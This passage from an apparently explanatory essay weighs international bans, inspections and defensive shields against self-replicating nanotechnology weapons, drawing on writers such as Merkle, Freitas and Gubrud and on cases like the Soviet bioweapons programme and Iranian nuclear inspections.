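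Foresight Institute's *Merkle to ACM* gives the most extreme version of the critics' reply that a ban would mainly hold back responsible groups. In it, Ralph Merkle says that relinquishment "unless it is absolutely 100 percent effective, is not effective at all". A ban that stopped most groups would deprive the others of published results, suppliers and trained staff, which might delay them for years, so Merkle's claim is too strong as a general rule. It is much more convincing for a capable state, which can train its own staff and needs only one successful programme.

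Freitas quotes the law professor Glenn Reynolds, who blames Britain's 1875 ban on private experiments with explosives and rockets for the fact that German missiles later fell on London "rather than the other way around". The example is weak because the law did not stop the British government from developing weapons, and British bombers did far more damage to German cities than German rockets did to London.

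Relinquishment would prohibit molecular factories as well as the weapon, so every member would have to give up cheap goods and better medicine, and would be more tempted to cheat as those became more valuable. Freitas's narrower ban avoids this problem, but it allows research that would make cheating easier, because anyone with a molecular factory would have most of the tools to build a replicator.

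### Could anyone check?

Gubrud thought that countries could fairly reliably verify a promise not to build weapons on a massive scale. He saw the mass of weapons as the most dangerous part of the arms race he feared, and millions of tonnes of them would be hard to hide. If a country let others keep monitoring equipment on its territory, they could confirm that it was not preparing to build that many.

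A replicator does not need that mass until after its release. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* warns that the technology could allow large-scale weapons production from "an extremely small manufacturing base". Inspectors can look for a uranium enrichment plant because it needs large buildings and special materials, but a replicator programme might need one laboratory and a few grams of carbon.

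The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a secret biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit to the programme until 1992. The treaty had no inspectors, but even good inspectors might have struggled to tell weapons research from vaccine research.

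Testing might reveal a replicator programme. A builder would want to test whether the machine could survive rain, digest wood and escape a shield, and could not do all of this in a sealed laboratory. Nuclear inspectors already look for tiny traces of forbidden work. In 2003 they found particles of highly enriched uranium at Natanz in Iran, although much of the contamination turned out to have come from imported equipment. Inspectors might find replicators in the same way, by collecting soil and water around suspicious sites, if they knew what to look for.

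Freitas's surveillance programme could serve the same purpose, because it could detect an outdoor test as well as an attack. It would be much less likely to detect work done inside a sealed building.

A shield would be even harder to verify than a ban. Its designers would have to build hostile replicators to test it, or at least simulate them in detail, so an inspector who found plans for a weapon could not tell whether they were for testing the shield or for an attack. The finished shield would put one country's machines inside another's forests, cities and people. If the first country also controlled the machines' updates, its rival would have good reason to see the shield as the infiltration that Gubrud warned about.

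Joint ownership could reduce this suspicion. Rival countries could build the monitors together, inspect each batch, and require several governments to approve any change to the list of targets. But a fast attack with a new design might require an update within minutes, and a country that planned such an attack could refuse to approve it. The shield would therefore need some power to act without unanimous consent, and its members would fear granting that power more than any other.

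Several writers therefore want the institutions in place before the technology exists. An essay published by Nanotechnology Now urges the United States to lead a cooperative system of international regulation, and the Pari Center's *Nanotechnology And Mass Destruction* calls on existing arms-control bodies to take up the subject. Gubrud thought that countries would eventually need a single international security system, with limits on their own forces. He admitted that the system would require unprecedented cooperation and could collapse if countries kept threatening one another.

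He also noted that agreement is easiest in peacetime, but the public then worries least about war and puts the least pressure on governments. Once a crisis begins, a country may withdraw from a weak agreement and send the inspectors home. Iran removed 27 of the nuclear inspectors' cameras in June 2022, while talks on restoring an earlier agreement were stalled. A replicator with a τ of one day could grow from one gram to 8,000 tonnes in 23 days, so a treaty against such weapons would need monitoring that continued after talks failed.
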